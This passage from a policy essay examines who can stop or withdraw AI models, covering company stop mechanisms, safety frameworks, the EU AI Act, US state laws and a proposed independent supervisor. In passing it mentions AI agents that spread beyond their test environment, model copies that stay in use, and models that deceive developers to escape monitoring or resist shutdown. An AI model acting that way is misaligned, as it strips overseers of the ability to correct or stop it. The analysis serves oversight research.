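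According to 凤凰网, whenever a job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and it refuses the request if somebody has marked the job as stopped. The 35-second delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. Monitoring software can also pause a job without waiting for a person.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the models under its control stop producing output, which reverses the usual default. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another automatic stop, which the company added for training. Models train without internet access, and the work stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

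The 35 seconds start only after a person or the monitoring software decides to stop the job. On July 19, the time between the alert and the first shutdown was more than 500 times as long. Because a central register shows what is running, Control Room would probably have helped more during the next ten days, when OpenAI kept finding copies of the research model still in use.

There are separate arrangements for taking customer-facing models offline. Stopping by default suits these models less well, because a fault in the control system could cut off ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people.

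OpenAI may also change the default for training as a whole, so that continuing a run would require justification. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The framework was still being written that month, and its effect will depend on who can reject the documents.

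### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain an unusually clear promise to withdraw a running model. Under the 2025 version, if a deployed model turned out to need stronger safeguards and no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would replace it with a less capable model until the safeguards were ready. The company also promised to rehearse emergencies, including having to restrict access to a deployed model.

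Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still expected to delay development if it was leading the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes regular reports on risk.

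The new policy is more realistic about competition, but it gives employees weaker grounds for calling for a halt. Under the old policy, an engineer could argue from a test result that the policy required one. Now the engineer has to persuade the company's leaders that the risk is too high, and perhaps also that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the main decisions under it. A board supervises them, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects most of its directors. The Trust cannot itself order a halt, and replacing directors would take far longer than most incidents allow.

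The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a governance body has to approve it. The company extended this review to some large internal deployments. It promises to update the safety case and safeguards after release as evidence changes, but it names no person who can withdraw the model and sets no deadline for deciding whether to do so.

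Microsoft's draft governs the model's behavior. Besides the ban on resisting shutdown, Rosenbacke and colleagues list three prohibitions. A model must not expand its scope without permission, adopt goals nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. These rules would make a stop order more likely to work. The draft could create a stop right if Microsoft named the people who may give that order and said when they should.

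### Two models that customers never received

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI gave up sales and perhaps some ground to competitors, but it only had to withhold a model, not shut down one already in use.

Withdrawing an established product is harder than delaying a launch, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. In the earlier example, a company that bore a fifth of the loss would withdraw its product only if the probability of danger exceeded 67 percent. If holding back an unreleased model cost the same company 2 instead of 40, it would do so above 9 percent. A company's willingness to delay a launch is therefore weak evidence that it would withdraw a popular product over the same fault.

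Anthropic made a broader decision two months later, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In August the company had maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

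The November pause covers future models rather than a single product, so it could cost Anthropic more than GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI. It does not take existing models away from anyone. Under a pause in *general* release, Anthropic could still give new models to selected customers, as it did with Mythos 5.

Neither decision necessarily stops staff and automated agents from using a model inside the company, even if it is never released to the public. A rule that applies only at launch would not have covered the research model behind most of the July intrusion.

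### When OpenAI's board used its power in 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The dispute was about who should run the company, not whether to halt an AI system. It is still a useful test of whether a board can sustain an unpopular decision, because nobody seriously disputed the directors' legal power to dismiss him.

Four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

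In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority, but the staff and Microsoft had much of the real authority. OpenAI's value depended on employees who could leave together, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because the company was preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued it at about $86 billion.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore not evidence of how staff would have reacted to a warning that a model was dangerous.

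Employees might have been more supportive of a halt than of Altman's dismissal, because a halt requires them to stop one system rather than accept a new leader, and engineers can examine the evidence for themselves. A halt can also do some good before anyone overturns it. Opponents needed five days to reverse Altman's dismissal, and a halt of that length would have been enough to stop the July 2026 test agents before they reached Hugging Face.

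A halt would be harder in other ways. Directors do not hold the passwords, so they need staff to switch the system off and keep it off. A long halt could also threaten the same investments and share sales. OpenAI's safety committee met no resistance when it asked for two delays, but those delays cost the company much less than withdrawing ChatGPT would. The committee has not yet had to use its authority against determined opposition from staff and investors.

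The old board weakened its position by acting suddenly and explaining little. A committee that publishes its conditions for a stop in advance, and can show the evidence that met them, would give employees a reason to cooperate.

### Suspension and recall under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires both the technology to stop an AI system and the authority to use it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help decide who receives welfare benefits.

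The developer must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can safely halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the developer and the regulator. A developer with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

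This duty applies even if the deployer is not sure of the danger. A duty to suspend would give the bank in the earlier example, which bought a model for contacting borrowers, a strong reason to negotiate a stop right with the vendor. It would also give a manager who wants to turn a model off a legal reason to do so. But "authority" is a loose term, and the Act does not clearly entitle the person overseeing the system to stop it without asking a superior. An organization could still give its overseers a stop button and discourage them from pressing it.

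These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. National regulators can order a developer to fix, withdraw or recall a system that poses a risk and breaks the Act, but they have fewer grounds for such orders until these duties take effect.

The Act will not cover some harmful systems. Its high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, which was Robodebt's purpose. But its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act probably would not cover Robodebt's income averaging.

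The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. After a breach, or if an evaluation raises serious concerns about large-scale risks, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a demand can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

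This is the closest AI law comes to giving a regulator a stop right over a chatbot, but the Commission is unlikely to use it in an emergency. It would normally need to gather information or evaluate the model first, and may open a dialogue with the developer. The US government stopped Fable 5 within about a day in June 2026, but it used export law, which is designed for other purposes.

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it agree to define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept. If a model exceeds that level, they must act before proceeding, and one option is to withdraw the model. They must also assign responsibility for managing these risks at each level of the organization, but the code doesn't require them to give any one person a stop right.

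The Act covers some internal systems but not others. A bank that builds a high-risk credit model for its own use will have to meet the high-risk duties, as will a company that sells one. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The rules for general-purpose models mostly depend on market release, though they can also cover the earlier development of a model that the company later sells. They probably wouldn't cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

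### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which could easily be less than a company would lose by withdrawing a popular model.

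No California official can order a halt under the law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a model, to have the ability to shut it down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, covers OpenAI's released models and "in some cases" internal ones that might circumvent oversight. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model without more safeguards if the remaining risk is too high, and response teams investigate incidents and contain them where necessary.

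The state enforces whatever a company has promised, so a company that promises less is less exposed to penalties. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's legal framework leaves out the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a Critical model. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation and says the newer legal framework applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. Both descriptions can be true, since OpenAI may fully intend to keep its promise to halt and still avoid a state penalty if it breaks it.

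The reporting duty also has a gap, because a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody in July, so whether the law required a report would depend on how officials read these conditions.

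New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has requirements similar to California's but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. A report within 72 hours can help officials put pressure on a company, but neither state has given them the power to stop a model if the company refuses.

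### A supervisor who could say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose to fill this gap in stages. First, a company would publish a map of who holds each power to stop a system and who can override it, and would name a person, not a committee, for every consequential decision. Their definition of such decisions includes classifying an incident as minor, so a named person at OpenAI would have had to take responsibility for letting the test run continue on June 27.

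Software agents would also need a named owner, a short statement of their purpose and an expiry date. After that date an agent would stop unless its owner renewed it. This is an easy way to make forgotten systems stop by default. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 percent of organizations had discovered unapproved agents on their systems, while just a fifth had a set way to retire agents they no longer needed. They consider the survey rough because a seller of control tools paid for it.

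In the second stage, companies would sign a contract that places an independent supervisor inside each company, with the same access as an employee. All the companies would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its supervisor directly. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

At the end of this process, a person who does not report to the chief executive could stop the company from starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model, or running autonomous agents outside an isolated test environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that legislation will eventually be needed, because a company could withdraw from the contract or move its work elsewhere.

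The idea of backing mild measures with stronger ones comes from banking, where supervisors can send a letter, issue an order or, in the worst case, withdraw a licence. Supervisors use the mild measures far more often, and banks take them seriously because they know stronger ones may follow.

In November 2026 OpenAI started a pilot in which four outside research groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The groups could reveal a danger much earlier than an outside investigation would. But a month earlier, Rosenbacke and colleagues argued about similar plans at Anthropic that an evaluator without the power to act is only an auditor.

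Two of the three stops on their list prevent something from starting, and the third covers only agents, so a supervisor with these powers could not have withdrawn GPT-4o or switched off Grok's image editing. Adding the power to suspend a released model after a defined warning would fix this, but false stops would do much more harm because people would already depend on the model.

Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting such reviews. They disclose this and present the proposal as an untested starting point.

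### Objections to an outside supervisor

A company might capture its supervisor, because the supervisor would depend on the company for information and many of the people with enough expertise would have worked at an AI company or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that common funding, a waiting period before people move between the company and the supervisor, and a rule that the company cannot dismiss the supervisor would reduce the dependence but not remove it.

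Even an independent supervisor can fail to act. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to record its decisions not to intervene, so that others can review them.

The supervisor could also stop systems too often, because it would not bear the losses from a false stop and the public would probably blame it more for a disaster it allowed than for a useful product it delayed. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, rules on how much evidence a stop needs, and a fast appeal. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had none of these limits.

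Publishing who can stop a system would also show an attacker or an impatient investor whom to pressure, and publishing a detailed record of a decision could reveal a weakness in a model. Under the proposal, the public would see only a summary, while the supervisor would keep the evidence and the names of employees who had objected. This would protect junior staff, but outsiders would have to trust the supervisor's account of the evidence, though they could check the dates and how often a challenge changed a decision.

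The most difficult objection is that a company may lose customers to rivals that keep operating if it is the only one to accept a supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have the stops take effect only after a set number of companies had signed.

Even partial agreement could make a large difference. In the earlier example, the company lost 10 units by halting, 6 of them from customers switching to rivals, which raised its threshold from 17 to 33 percent. Suppose rivals with four fifths of the remaining market sign up and would halt too. If the switching customers would otherwise have divided among rivals in proportion to market share, the loss to rivals falls from 6 units to 1.2, and the threshold to 21 percent.

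This calculation assumes that the companies outside the agreement stay small, but they might grow quickly by selling what the others have stopped. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already covers a similar case. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A supervisor could check whether those conditions were met, but only at companies that had let one in. Once a model's weights are public, there is no single company for a supervisor to join.
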